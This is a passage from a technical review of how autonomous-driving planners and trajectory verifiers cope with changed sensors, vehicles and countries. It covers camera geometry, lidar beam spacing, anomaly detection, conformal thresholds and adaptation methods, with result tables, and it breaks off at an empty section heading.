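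The raised camera causes the opposite mistake, making the verifier reject a safe plan. Braking at 4.2 m/s² stops the car after about 27 metres, safely short of the lorry, but the verifier estimates that the lorry is only 25 metres away.

An error in camera height also rescales widths. If the camera moves from 1.5 to 1.2 metres, a 2.4-metre gap between parked cars appears to be 3 metres wide. A car 2 metres wide then appears to have 0.5 metres on each side instead of the actual 0.2, so DriveReferee's 0.4-metre alarm does not sound. Turning the camera one degree sideways has a similar effect, because a kerb 30 metres away then appears half a metre from its true position.

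By this reasoning, a verifier moved from a tall vehicle to a low one tends to make more false acceptances, and one moved from a low vehicle to a tall one tends to make more false rejections. These results are calculated for an idealised verifier, and nobody has measured the effect on a real one.

### Lenses, image shape and missing cameras

A wider lens has a shorter focal length. For an image 1,280 pixels across, the focal length is about 1,005 pixels with a 65-degree view and 640 with a 90-degree view. A network trained on images from the narrower lens would therefore estimate the distance to an object 30 metres away as about 47 metres when given images from the wider one.

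In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) compared these two lenses on the same simulated SUV. They recorded the traffic in 115 CARLA scenes and replayed it exactly under 14 camera rigs (a rig is a vehicle's full set of cameras). Some rigs differed from a base version only in camera position, rotation, lens or number, while others imitated vehicles from sports cars to fire engines. The researchers trained four object detectors on individual rigs and tested them on the others. When the lens changed, three of the four detectors almost completely stopped working.

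Resizing an image can have a similar effect. If software halves an image's height, a point 50 pixels below the horizon ends up 25 pixels below it, which doubles the estimated distance unless the software also halves the vertical focal length. Cropping the top of an image moves the horizon to a different row, and a network trained on images with the horizon in the original row makes the same mistake as it would with a pitch error.

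A missing camera removes part of the scene. DriveVer, for example, relies on four camera views, and if it lost one, it could not reconstruct a cyclist visible only in that view. *Lagrange* (2026) reports that its planner's collision rate on nuScenes stayed below 1% when one camera dropped out. That is a loose bound, since good planners have collision rates near 0.1% with every camera working. An extra camera does no harm if the system does not use it, but a network built for six views cannot use a seventh without changes.

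### Moving detectors between camera rigs

Bader and colleagues also propose a way to predict how badly a detector will transfer, using only the specifications of the cameras. Their measure pairs each camera on one rig with a similar camera on the other and computes a cost for each pair:

cost = λ_t × difference in position + λ_r × difference in angle + λ_f × difference in field of view

It averages these costs and adds a penalty if the rigs have different numbers of cameras. The researchers fitted the weights on the SUV rigs, then used the measure to rank transfers between other rigs. For three detectors, the correlation between the predicted ranking and the actual losses was 0.72 to 0.80. For the fourth, Fast-BEV, it was only 0.10.

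The most harmful camera change depends on the detector. The paper concludes that camera position matters most because λ_t is the largest weight, but the weights apply to different units, metres for position and apparently degrees for field of view. With the weights for the BEVDet detector, a 25-degree change in field of view counts as much as moving every camera by 2.3 metres. Removing the field-of-view term lowered the correlation by about 0.4 for two detectors, while removing the position term hardly changed it. The reverse was true for a third detector, PETR. The penalty for the number of cameras contributed almost nothing.

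Varied training data did not solve the problem. Bader and colleagues trained one detector on a mixture of data from six rigs, using no more data in total than they used for a single rig. On three rigs outside that mixture, it was 38 to 71% less accurate than detectors trained on those rigs.

Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, simulated a more ordinary change, from an SUV to a subcompact car with cameras 50 centimetres lower and closer together. They used CARLA because no public dataset had recorded the same real scenes with two complete camera sets at different heights. BEVFormer was among the most robust detectors. It starts from points in space and uses the camera data to find the matching pixels, so it does not have to estimate each pixel's depth first. Training on images that a renderer had converted to the smaller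 car's viewpoint improved all the detectors.

### What calibration can correct

Calibration data give each camera's focal length, position and angle. With these data, the flat-road formula corrects exactly for a change in camera height. With the height set to 1.8 metres instead of 1.5, it again gives a distance of 30 metres for the lorry at 60 pixels.

Kumar and colleagues argue that such a formula overestimates distance when the camera rises, even with the correct height. Their derivation omits the term for the object's movement in the image, which offsets the added height. In the lorry example, this omission means dividing by 50 pixels instead of 60, which gives 36 metres. The formula itself has no such error on a flat road, but their experiments did find overestimates, so the network may mislocate the point where an object meets the road. Their detector averages the formula's estimate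 with an ordinary learned one, which errs in the opposite direction. They report that this improved accuracy at unfamiliar heights by more than 45%.

A learned network may be unable to use correct calibration data. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on nuScenes scenes re-rendered from other camera positions, so the streets stayed the same. The table gives displacement errors in metres.

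| Planner | Original | Tilted 10° (pitch −10°) | 0.7 m lower | 1 m higher | 1 m forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP (no images) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| SparseDrive | 0.61 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 1.27 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 | 0.96 | 1.21 | 1.46 | 1.57 |
| World4Drive | 0.48 | 0.64 | 5.01 | 1.06 | 7.10 |
| World4Drive, modified by Hashimoto and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 6.61 |
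| VR-Drive | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The modified planner uses calibration data and estimated depth to compute each pixel's position in space, then passes these positions to the network. It also takes features from a large network pretrained on 3D geometry, which helped with most changes but not when the cameras moved forward. To find out why, the researchers kept the new images but computed the pixel positions from the old calibration. The error fell from 6.61 metres to 0.51, almost as low as with the original cameras. The network had learned to rely on the exact pattern of positions that one rig produces, so the correct positions for the moved cameras caused more error than incorrect ones that fit the familiar pattern.

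That does not make the old calibration safe to use. AD-MLP uses no images, yet it had the lowest displacement error in every column, so a low error is poor evidence that a planner has located other vehicles correctly.

VR-Drive degraded the least of the planners that use images. It had trained on views rendered from random camera positions, which suggests that a network has to train on several calibrations before it can use a new one. Training on rendered images may also have helped, since the test images were also rendered.

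Calibration data cannot show what is in a blind spot or restore the detail that a wide lens loses on distant objects. Braking and loading also change the car's pitch, and a workshop calibration does not account for these changes unless the car measures them while driving.

### Lidar beams, placement and timing

A lidar's beams spread apart with distance. Suppose one lidar has 64 beams evenly spaced over 40 vertical degrees and another has 32 over the same angle. At 60 metres, neighbouring beams are about 0.65 metres apart vertically for the 64-beam lidar and 1.3 metres apart for the 32-beam lidar. A car 1.5 metres high therefore gets two or three rows of points from the first but only one or two from the second. A network trained on the denser pattern may miss the car in the sparser one, and a verifier using its output may then approve a plan that hits the car.

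A lidar's blind spots depend on where it is mounted. On a bus 3 metres high and 2.5 metres wide, a lidar 0.3 metres above the middle of the roof cannot detect a 1.7-metre-tall pedestrian within about 5 metres of the side, because the edge of the roof blocks the beams. On an ordinary car, the same lidar would detect at least the pedestrian's head, even when the pedestrian was almost at the door. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a competition with a track on unfamiliar lidar placements, adds that small calibration errors can shift every detected object in the same direction.

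Some real lidar recordings largely separate the effect of the sensor from that of the place. *3DLabelProp* (2025) points to PandaSet, in which two different lidars scanned the same scenes at the same time. In *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025) collected data from a robotaxi and a bus in the same region of Japan. The taxi has a 128-beam lidar on its roof and smaller ones around it, while the bus has lidars at the front, rear and front corners. The table gives a detector's accuracy (mean average precision) on the bus recordings.

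| Training data | All objects | Cars | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 53.1 | 72.0 | 36.4 |
| Taxi, then 10% of the bus data | 61.8 | 73.7 | 70.9 |
| Taxi, then all the bus data | 64.6 | 74.6 | 82.1 |
| Both together | 64.5 | 75.0 | 86.6 |

A detector trained only on the bus data scored 62.0, so the change of vehicle lowered the score by about 9 points, and a tenth of the bus data was enough to recover almost all of them. Accuracy on cars barely fell, while accuracy on buses more than doubled after training on both sets. The routes may explain some of that gap. The detector trained on both sets scored much higher on buses in the bus recordings (86.6) than in the taxi recordings (66.4), so the two vehicles may have encountered different kinds of buses. The method failed without human labels, as training on labels that a larger detector had produced for the bus data lowered the score to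 52.0.

Sensor readings can also differ because they are recorded at different moments. If a lidar scan is a tenth of a second older than the camera image and an oncoming car approaches at a relative speed of 30 m/s, the car's position differs by 3 metres between the two. If the vehicle carrying the sensors is turning at 20 degrees per second, the same delay rotates its view by 2 degrees and shifts a kerb 30 metres away by about a metre. The system can correct the kerb's position using accurate timestamps and the vehicle's own motion, but for the oncoming car it also needs an estimate of that car's speed. These figures are illustrative calculations, not measurements of a driving model.

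### When a larger vehicle changes the verdict

Even with perfect perception, a plan can be safe for one vehicle and not for another. In a slow turn, the rear wheels run closer to the inside of the bend than the front wheels. If the middle of the front axle follows a circle of radius R and the distance between the axles is L, the rear axle cuts in by

R − √(R² − L²)

When the front axle follows a curve with a radius of 10 metres, the rear axle cuts inside that path by 0.37 metres for a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase and by 2 metres for a bus with a 6-metre wheelbase. A path that keeps the car's rear wheels half a metre from the kerb would take the bus's rear wheels more than a metre past it. The scene and the path of the front axle are the same, but the correct verdict changes, so this is a shift in p(y | x, τ).

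NAVSIM's evaluator checks the corners of one car, so verifiers trained on its scores learn to judge driving for that car. DriveVer and DriveReward-1B have no input for the vehicle's dimensions, so more accurate cameras would not help them judge a bus. The fixed rule in DriveReferee also checks the car's corners, but its developers could enter new dimensions without retraining.

*MVAdapt* (Oh and Park, 2026) measured how well a planner transfers between vehicles in CARLA. The planner, TransFuser++, had a driving score of 80.3 in the saloon it was trained for. It averaged 19.3 across 27 other models and 28.8 across another 31, most of them with artificially varied physical properties. The vehicles differ in mass, engine and gearing as well as size, and a controller with fixed settings followed every plan, so the drop reflects all of these differences and how well the controller suits each vehicle.

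MVAdapt gives the planner a description of the vehicle, including its dimensions, mass and engine. After training on the 27 vehicle models, it scored 78.2 on them and 63.0 on the 31 unfamiliar vehicles. It scored only 30.4 with a large lorry that was absent from its training, completing every route but committing many violations. Further training on about 37,000 frames of driving with that lorry raised the score to 61.9.

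The planner's score also depended on how the description was fed into the network. On a separate set of routes, appending it to the planner's other inputs raised the score only from 25.4 to 32.1, while the full method reached 82.5. A verifier might benefit from the same information, but Oh and Park did not test one.

### GTRS, a trajectory scorer trained on rotated images

*Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes GTRS, which won the 2025 NAVSIM challenge. A generator proposes 100 trajectories for each scene, and a scorer ranks them together with those on a fixed list. The scorer uses the front camera view and the central parts of the front-left and front-right views.

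One version, GTRS-Dense, trains on a list of 16,384 trajectories. In each training iteration, the researchers randomly leave out half of them (dropout) so that the scorer does not depend on particular entries. When driving, it uses a list of 8,192 trajectories plus the 100 proposals. The table shows how each step affected the EPDMS on Navhard's recorded and synthetic scenes. The overall score is roughly the product of the other two.

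| Candidates available | Recorded scenes | Synthetic scenes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 proposals, random choice | 60.9 | 40.8 | 25.6 |
| 100 proposals, scored | 76.6 | 48.6 | 36.7 |
| List of 16,384 | 78.1 | 50.2 | 39.7 |
| List of 16,384 and 100 proposals | 77.4 | 52.7 | 40.8 |
| List of 8,192 and 100 proposals | 71.8 | 57.3 | 42.0 |
| The same, after training with dropout | 73.1 | 59.0 | 43.4 |

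The scorer chose among the generator's proposals far better than chance, although it had never trained on them. This result directly measures transfer to new candidates. The shorter list lowered the score in recorded scenes and raised it in synthetic ones, as it did for ZTRS.

Another version, GTRS-Aug, trains on images rotated sideways, with the correct trajectories adjusted to match. It also uses refinement, in which an additional network layer learns during training to distinguish between the highest-scoring trajectories. The targets for these come partly from a slowly updated copy of the scorer, called the teacher:

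target = correct score + clip(teacher's score − correct score, −δ, δ)

The clip function limits how far the teacher's score can move the target from the correct score, to at most δ in either direction. If the correct score is 1, the teacher's score is 0.7, and δ is 0.1, then the target is 0.9.

Together, augmentation and refinement raised the overall score from 40.6 to 43.4. Most of the gain came in synthetic scenes, where the score rose from 54.1 to 56.9. In recorded scenes, it rose from 73.4 to 75.0. Li, Yao and colleagues did not test the two techniques separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain, if any, came from the rotated images.

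GTRS-Aug was not clearly safer than GTRS-Dense. In two comparisons using the same image network and resolution, its overall score was higher by 0.4 and 1.3 points. But in synthetic scenes its collision-avoidance score was lower, at 87.9 versus 91.4 in the first comparison and 89.5 versus 91.9 in the second. Its progress score in those scenes was 6 to 11 points higher. The two versions trained on different lists, which could also explain these differences. Combining six scorers gave the best overall result, 49.4, close to the 51.3 of a rule-based planner with perfect knowledge of the surroundings.

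These results provide only narrow evidence about sensors. The synthetic scenes show the street from other car positions, with some blur and distortion, but the cameras stay in the same place on the car. Li, Yao and colleagues did not test lidar, another vehicle, a missing camera, or a different camera height, pitch or lens.

Even the rotated training images may not prepare the scorer for a camera that has twisted on its mount. In training, the correct trajectory rotates with the image, as if the whole car had turned. If only the camera has turned, the correct trajectory relative to the car stays the same, and a scorer trained this way could prefer one that veers to the side.

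### HEAT and training across datasets

Developers could instead pool recordings from many vehicles. In *HEAT*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained planners jointly on nuScenes, NAVSIM and a tenth of the Waymo set. NAVSIM and Waymo provide eight camera views, while nuScenes provides six, so the researchers added two blank images to each nuScenes scene.

Simply mixing the data made existing planners worse on NAVSIM. LAW's PDMS fell from 84.6 with NAVSIM data alone to 72.3 with all three datasets, and LTF's fell from 83.8 to 55.6. HEAT avoids this loss by organising the training around what the car does:

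1. A preliminary model learns to predict the image features of the next moment from the current images and the path the human driver took.
2. The researchers sort all the scenes into 18 groups by the shape of that path, whichever dataset they come from, and average the features in each group.
3. The planner then learns to produce features close to its group's average and far from the others. It also uses stored features from similar manoeuvres to correct its first draft of a path.

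HEAT can therefore group a left turn recorded with six cameras with one recorded with eight. When trained on all three datasets, it reached a PDMS of 85.2. Without the grouping and the stored features, the same planner scored 71.4 when trained on all three and 83.2 when trained on NAVSIM alone. In plots of the planner's internal features, scenes clustered by dataset without these additions and by path with them.

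The NAVSIM-only planner had displacement errors of 5.98 metres on nuScenes and 6.43 metres on Waymo, which HEAT reduced to 0.35 and 0.68 metres. The streets and the sensors change together, as countries and cameras do in GeoDrive-Bench, so the comparison does not isolate the error caused by the cameras. Cho and colleagues did not test HEAT on a fourth dataset, and the network could be using the blank images to recognise nuScenes scenes. HEAT is also a planner rather than a verifier. Developers who pool data to train a verifier would need to test the verifier separately on each vehicle, since LAW and LTF lost accuracy on a dataset they had already handled well.

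## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and adapting to them

A verifier returns a score for every plan, even in a scene unlike anything in its training data. Developers can add a detector that raises an alarm in unfamiliar conditions, so the car slows down or stops instead of relying on the score. They can also adapt the models to the new conditions. Most of the evidence on detection comes from planners, trajectory predictors and robots, and all the measured gains from adaptation are for planners.

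### Distance from the training data

Inside a network, each image becomes a list of numbers called features. A feature-distance detector measures how far the features of a new scene lie from those of the training scenes. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

where z is the new scene's feature list, μ is the training average, and Σ is the covariance, which describes how much the features vary and which ones vary together. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the training images have an average brightness of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, an image with a brightness of 40 has a distance of 3. Another measure is the average distance to the k most similar training scenes, which works better when the training data form separate clusters, such as day and night.

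*SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection in robots, describes a variant whose alarm score is the distance to recorded successes minus the distance to recorded failures. An unusual scene then scores high only if it is closer to the failures. The drawback is that developers need recorded failures.

Detecting unusual images does not always help identify bad plans. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested monitors for a planner called VAD and reports their AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5. One monitor measured how unusual the front-camera features were and scored 0.500. A supervised monitor that used features from the planning stage did much better.

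A high AUROC can mislead, since a monitor can achieve it by recognising turns without distinguishing good turns from bad ones. When failure was defined as disagreement in heading, the navigation command alone reached an AUROC of 0.795, because such disagreement is common in turns and rare on straight roads. Similarly, a verifier's scores can match plan quality across scenes but not within them.

Missing an unfamiliar condition is more dangerous for a verifier than raising a false alarm. A junction in New York may look so much like the San Francisco junctions in the training data that the feature distance is small and the detector doesn't flag it, yet the verifier approves an illegal right turn on red. If the images really are alike, no image-based detector can find this error, but a location check can, by comparing the car's position with a list of places whose rules the verifier has learned.

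### Disagreement among several models

Developers can also train several verifiers on the same data from different random starting points. Training pushes them towards similar scores in familiar scenes, but their scores may diverge elsewhere. If five verifiers score a plan 8, 8, 7, 8 and 8, the average is probably more reliable than if they score it 9, 2, 6, 8 and 3. When choosing between plans, disagreement about the differences between the plans' scores matters more than disagreement about the scores themselves, because an error that shifts every plan's score equally doesn't affect the choice.

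Running five networks takes a lot of compute. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a method for robots that needs less. It makes small changes to the weights of one trained model and measures how much the model's actions change as a result.

Models can also agree and all be wrong. Five verifiers trained in Boston would probably all give a higher score to keeping right on an empty street in Singapore, where people drive on the left.

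*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) shows how many false alarms a weak detector can cause. The detector gives a robot policy the same instruction in different words and measures how much the resulting actions differ. In 500 trials under changed conditions, 51 of which ended in failure, its AUROC was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.68. When set to catch 80% of the failures, it also raised false alarms in 67.5% of the successful trials. That is about 41 correct alarms and 303 false ones, so only 12% of alarms were correct, barely more than the 10% expected if alarms were raised at random.

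A literature search found no published false-alarm and miss rates for a detector that monitors a driving verifier for unfamiliar conditions. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines suitable measures for a related task, trajectory prediction. It treats the move into unfamiliar conditions as a change in the prediction model's errors, and measures the false-alarm rate and the delay before detection. For example, a detector that runs ten times a second with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay, and at 15 m/s the car travels another 15 metres in unfamiliar conditions for each extra second before the detector responds.

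### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from calibration examples so that errors stay below a chosen rate. It makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution and works with any trained model. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) sets out the standard "split" version, which uses calibration examples kept separate from the training data. For a verifier used as a gate, it could work like this:

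1. Collect n unsafe plans, each from a separate drive, and compute the verifier's score for each.
2. Choose the highest acceptable rate of false acceptance, α.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Take the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and accept only plans that score above it. If k is larger than n, there are too few examples and the gate must reject every plan.

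With 99 unsafe plans and α = 5%, k is 95. If the 95th lowest score is 6.2, the gate accepts only plans that score above 6.2.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the order of the calibration plans and the new plan carries no information. A new unsafe plan's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only five of those places are above the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the verifier is inaccurate, but a poor verifier will produce a high threshold and reject many good plans.

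A lower α requires more examples, with a minimum of 19 unsafe plans for α = 5% and 999 for α = 0.1%. The examples must also be independent, which consecutive frames from one drive are not. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) calculates a cautious lower limit on a candidate trajectory's clearance. Because frames within a drive are dependent, it calibrates on whole drives and assumes exchangeability only between them. Under this approach, 10,000 frames from 20 drives count as 20 examples.

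The guarantee limits the share of unsafe plans that the gate accepts. It does not limit the share of accepted plans that are unsafe, because that also depends on how many unsafe plans the planner makes. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 plans in the set and α = 5%, the true rate at which the gate accepts unsafe plans has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so for a particular set it could easily be 7%. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested a stricter guarantee on nuScenes, which requires at least 90% of calibration sets to reach the promised level. The standard method met the average guarantee but not the stricter one.

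### Calibration in one country, use in another

Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write that conformal guarantees fail when the distribution shifts. In a hypothetical example, developers calibrate a gate in Boston so that it accepts 5% of unsafe plans. In Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, 30% of the unsafe plans drive on the right, and the gate accepts 80% of these because the verifier learned to prefer that side. If it still accepts 5% of the other unsafe plans, it accepts 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 5%, or 27.5%, of unsafe plans overall. The developers calculated the threshold correctly, but a new unsafe plan is no longer equally likely to rank anywhere among the unsafe plans used for calibration.

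The Japanese study of path selection by Li, Javanmardi and colleagues included a selector with a conformal threshold calibrated on the training areas. In the new areas, the errors failed a statistical test of exchangeability (p = 0.0035). With a tolerance of 5 metres, the selector abstained in every scene. At 15 metres, it fell back on a mixture of experts weighted by distance, and the average sideways offset was 15.9 metres, compared with 13.7 metres for always using the nearest area's expert.

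A change of country does not always have this effect. In another nuScenes test, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* calibrated a simple predictor of other road users' paths in Boston and used it in Singapore. The predictor assumes that they keep a constant velocity, so its errors depend on how road users move rather than on what the streets look like. The 90th-percentile error hardly changed (23.9 against 23.7 metres), but a limit of 24 metres is far too loose to show that a plan is safe. Calibrating on straight driving and testing on turns was harder, but a method that corrects for the shift reached the 90% target.

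### What weighted conformal prediction needs

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a change in how often situations occur. It gives each calibration example the weight

w = p_new(x, τ) / p_old(x, τ)

which is how common that input and trajectory are in the new conditions relative to the old ones. The threshold is then the lowest score at which the calibration plans at or below it carry at least a share 1 − α of the total weight, with the new plan's own weight included in the total.

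Suppose 9 of 99 unsafe calibration plans come from rainy drives, but half of the unsafe plans in the new city do. Each rainy plan then needs ten times the weight of each dry one. The threshold depends heavily on those nine plans, and the 99 examples provide only about as much information as 33 equally weighted ones.

Developers can estimate the weights without labels by training a classifier to distinguish old scenes from new ones. If the classifier gives a scene a probability c of being new, the weight is proportional to c / (1 − c). Errors in these estimates weaken the guarantee. The method also requires every kind of new situation to be possible in the old conditions. For example, reweighting can't correct for snow if none of the calibration plans come from snow.

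Weighting requires, above all, that the correct verdict for a given input and trajectory stay the same. It can correct for a city with more rain, but not for one where a right turn on red is illegal. In the second city, developers need unsafe plans labelled under the local rules, and with enough of them they can repeat the standard calibration. Rahaman and Deshmukh instead combine a generative model of the changed environment with "robust" conformal prediction, which allows for the difference between the model and reality. They tested this approach only in simulation.

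### Region as an input

*Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) adapted one planner to many places by giving it the region as an input, alongside the image, speed and navigation command. The researchers trained the planner on recordings from 11 locations, and it uses the region to adjust how strongly it relies on each image feature. They report improvements over comparable planners of more than 14% on recorded data and 30% in closed-loop tests in CARLA.

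A region label helps the network when the same image calls for different driving in different places. But the network learns each region from local driving, so a new region's label is useless until developers have collected data there. Later methods try to use less local data.

### RoCA and its codebook of driving behaviours

RoCA adds a codebook to an existing planner. The codebook has 112 groups of 64 entries, and each entry pairs a typical trajectory with a learned list of features, called a token, that represents the situation it belongs to. For a new scene with token e, RoCA first picks the most suitable group, with tokens B and trajectories W, then predicts a path and an uncertainty:

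path = average of W + κ(e, B) κ(B)⁻¹ (W − average of W)

variance = κ(e, e) − κ(e, B) κ(B)⁻¹ κ(B, e) + noise

Here κ measures the similarity between tokens. The predicted path is a blend of the stored paths, weighted according to how similar their situations are to the new scene. This method is called Gaussian-process regression. If a group had only one entry and κ ranged from 0 to 1, a similarity of 0.9 would give a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and a similarity of 0.1 would give 0.99, ignoring noise.

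The variance formula does not include the stored trajectories, so the variance is another measure of feature distance. It can be low on a Singapore street that resembles one in Boston, even if the stored paths keep to the wrong side of the road.

Training has three stages. First the planner learns as usual, then the codebook learns from recorded human paths and the planner's tokens, and finally the planner trains again with the codebook as a teacher. In a new city, the codebook's predictions can replace recorded paths as training targets, so the planner can adapt from camera images alone. The table gives results for SparseDrive from the June 2025 version of *RoCA*, with displacement errors in metres and collision rates in per cent.

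| Training | Boston to Singapore: error | Collisions | Singapore to Boston: error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home city only | 0.904 | 0.174 | 1.014 | 0.241 |
| Home city only, with codebook | 0.791 | 0.154 | 0.886 | 0.156 |
| Codebook, new city without recorded paths | 0.711 | 0.132 | 0.688 | 0.115 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on recorded paths | 0.544 | 0.114 | 0.671 | 0.122 |
| Codebook and recorded paths | 0.492 | 0.096 | 0.511 | 0.104 |

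When the planner was adapted from Boston to Singapore, recorded paths from Singapore still made a large difference. When it was adapted from Singapore to Boston, the codebook without recorded paths did almost as well as ordinary fine-tuning with them. All these results are open-loop, so they do not show whether the adapted planner would drive better.

The variance also helps developers decide which scenes to label. With 10% of the Singapore training data, RoCA had an error of 0.604 metres when training on the scenes with the highest variance and 0.656 metres when training on randomly chosen scenes. Choosing 15% at random still gave a higher error, 0.633 metres. A 2026 presentation of *RoCA* reports that selecting by variance also outperformed two other uncertainty methods, including deep ensembles, which measure disagreement among separately trained networks. In the presentation's test of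 transfer from simulation to real driving, a planner trained in CARLA had an error of 0.98 metres on nuScenes. The error fell to 0.68 metres with the codebook, 0.52 after adapting without recorded paths and 0.44 after adapting with them.

### NOMAD and practice on a new city's map

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* presents NOMAD, which needs a lane-level map of the new city, its speed limits and a rough estimate of traffic density. It does not use local recordings of human driving for training. The method has four steps:

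1. A planner learns to imitate human drivers in its home city.
2. A program places cars and destinations on the new city's map. For each city, the researchers used 3,200 map segments with eight arrangements each, or 25,600 scenarios.
3. Copies of the planner control the cars in a simulator. Each car gets a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
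4. Training increases the reward but penalises departures from the original planner's behaviour.

The objective is

expected reward − λ × KL(π₀ ‖ π)

where π₀ is the original planner, π is the adapted one and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the same measure of difference between probability distributions that DriveOPD uses, is large when the adapted planner drops actions to which the original gave a high probability. Without it, cars could learn to reach their destinations in ways that no human would drive.

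In closed-loop tests of transfer from Boston to Singapore, the success rate rose from 42% to more than 90%. A realism score, which compares features such as speed and time to collision with recorded human driving, rose from 0.679 to about 0.765. These results are much stronger evidence than a lower displacement error, because the planner's actions affected the situations it faced next.

However, success means coming close enough to the destination within the time limit, and the reward has no term for traffic lights or local priority rules. The planner also receives data on lanes and nearby vehicles directly instead of camera images, so the test leaves out perception errors. Training produces a series of planners, some more successful and others more realistic. A developer with no local recordings could measure their success in simulation but not their realism, so they could not fully judge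 which one to use.

### Fine-tuning the multi-expert planner

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues fine-tuned their planner on nuPlan's American cities, changing only a small set of add-on weights. Its sideways offset in Singapore improved from 8.64 to 5.60 metres, but its closed-loop score fell, and its compliance with the drivable area dropped from 0.97 to 0.76. Since a correct turn increases the offset, the improvement may not mean that the planner learned to handle Singapore. The researchers repeated the test with each of the other three cities held out, and closed-loop scores fell in all four cities, significantly in three.

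In Japan, the researchers fine-tuned all the experts on 20 scenes from one new area, the suburb, and 200 scenes from the four original areas, a method they call joint replay. The training reward comes from maps and routes, so it needs no recorded driving. The average offset across all three new areas fell from 12.4 to 6.9 metres.

Fine-tuning on the 20 new scenes alone could lower the offset further, to 4.0 metres in the best case, but most versions trained this way increased the offsets in the four original areas by a combined 17 to 38 metres, compared with 0.9 metres for joint replay. The new scenes contained no other road users, so the researchers could not measure collisions.

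Fine-tuning on altered training maps also improved the planner, without any data from the new areas. The altered maps had rotated lanes, bent centre lines and some boundaries removed, and the fine-tuning updated the weights that all the experts share. Combined with one of the experts, the fine-tuned version had an offset of 11.1 metres in the open park, compared with 31.9 metres for the nearest area's expert.

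### Adapting while driving

Test-time adaptation changes a model during use, without labels or a separate training phase. Fang and colleagues adapt only the scale and offset values in a planner's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a useful range. For each new frame, their method works as follows:

1. It measures how uncertain the planner's object detections are.
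2. It compares the car's present position with the position that a plan made one frame earlier gave for this moment.
3. It makes a small change that aims to reduce both the uncertainty and the position error, and limits how far each value can move from its recent average.
4. It keeps the change only if the earlier plan, recalculated with the new values, comes closer to the car's actual position. Otherwise, it restores the old values.

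This takes about 20 milliseconds per frame on average. The abstract gives the share of updated parameters as 0.11%, but the share calculated from the paper's parameter counts is about 0.01%.

The researchers tested the method on a SparseDrive planner trained only in Boston, where its displacement error was 0.61 metres. The recovered share in the table is the reduction in a district's error divided by the gap between that district's error and Boston's.

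| Singapore district | Error before (m) | Error after (m) | Gap recovered | Collisions before (%) | Collisions after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holland Village | 1.32 | 1.25 | 9.9% | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| One-North | 1.06 | 0.90 | 35.6% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.98 | 21.3% | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Most of the gap remained in every district. Closing it completely may be impossible, because Singapore seems to be harder than Boston even for planners trained in Singapore.

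These results are hard to apply to a self-driving car because of where the position signal comes from. A human drove the car in nuScenes, so its actual position shows the planner what a local driver did a moment ago. When a car follows its own plans, its position mostly shows how well it carried them out. If it drives down the wrong side of the road exactly as planned, it gets almost no error signal.

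A closed-loop test on Bench2Drive avoids this problem but gives weak evidence. With heavy image noise, adaptation raised the driving scores of all five planners. But the test had only ten routes, and where several configurations were available, the researchers reported the one with the highest adapted score. One planner scored higher with noise and adaptation (56.0) than without noise (54.6), which suggests that scores vary a lot by chance.

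Adaptation can also make a planner more accurate but less safe. In a test with noisy images, adapting with only the position signal reduced another planner's displacement error from 1.38 to 1.29 metres but raised its collision rate from 0.95% to 0.99%. Using both signals reduced the error to 1.25 metres and the collision rate to 0.72%. Without the check in step 4, the collision rate was 0.96%, slightly higher than with no adaptation.

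Li, Javanmardi and colleagues found a more extreme failure with TENT, an older method that adapts a model by making its outputs more certain. The average distance between the plans for different scenes fell from over 100 metres to about 10, so the planner was producing similar paths everywhere. Even so, the sideways offset fell to 3.4 metres, lower than with joint replay. Another method achieved a low offset by moving the car only 12 metres in eight seconds.

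### What adapting a verifier would require

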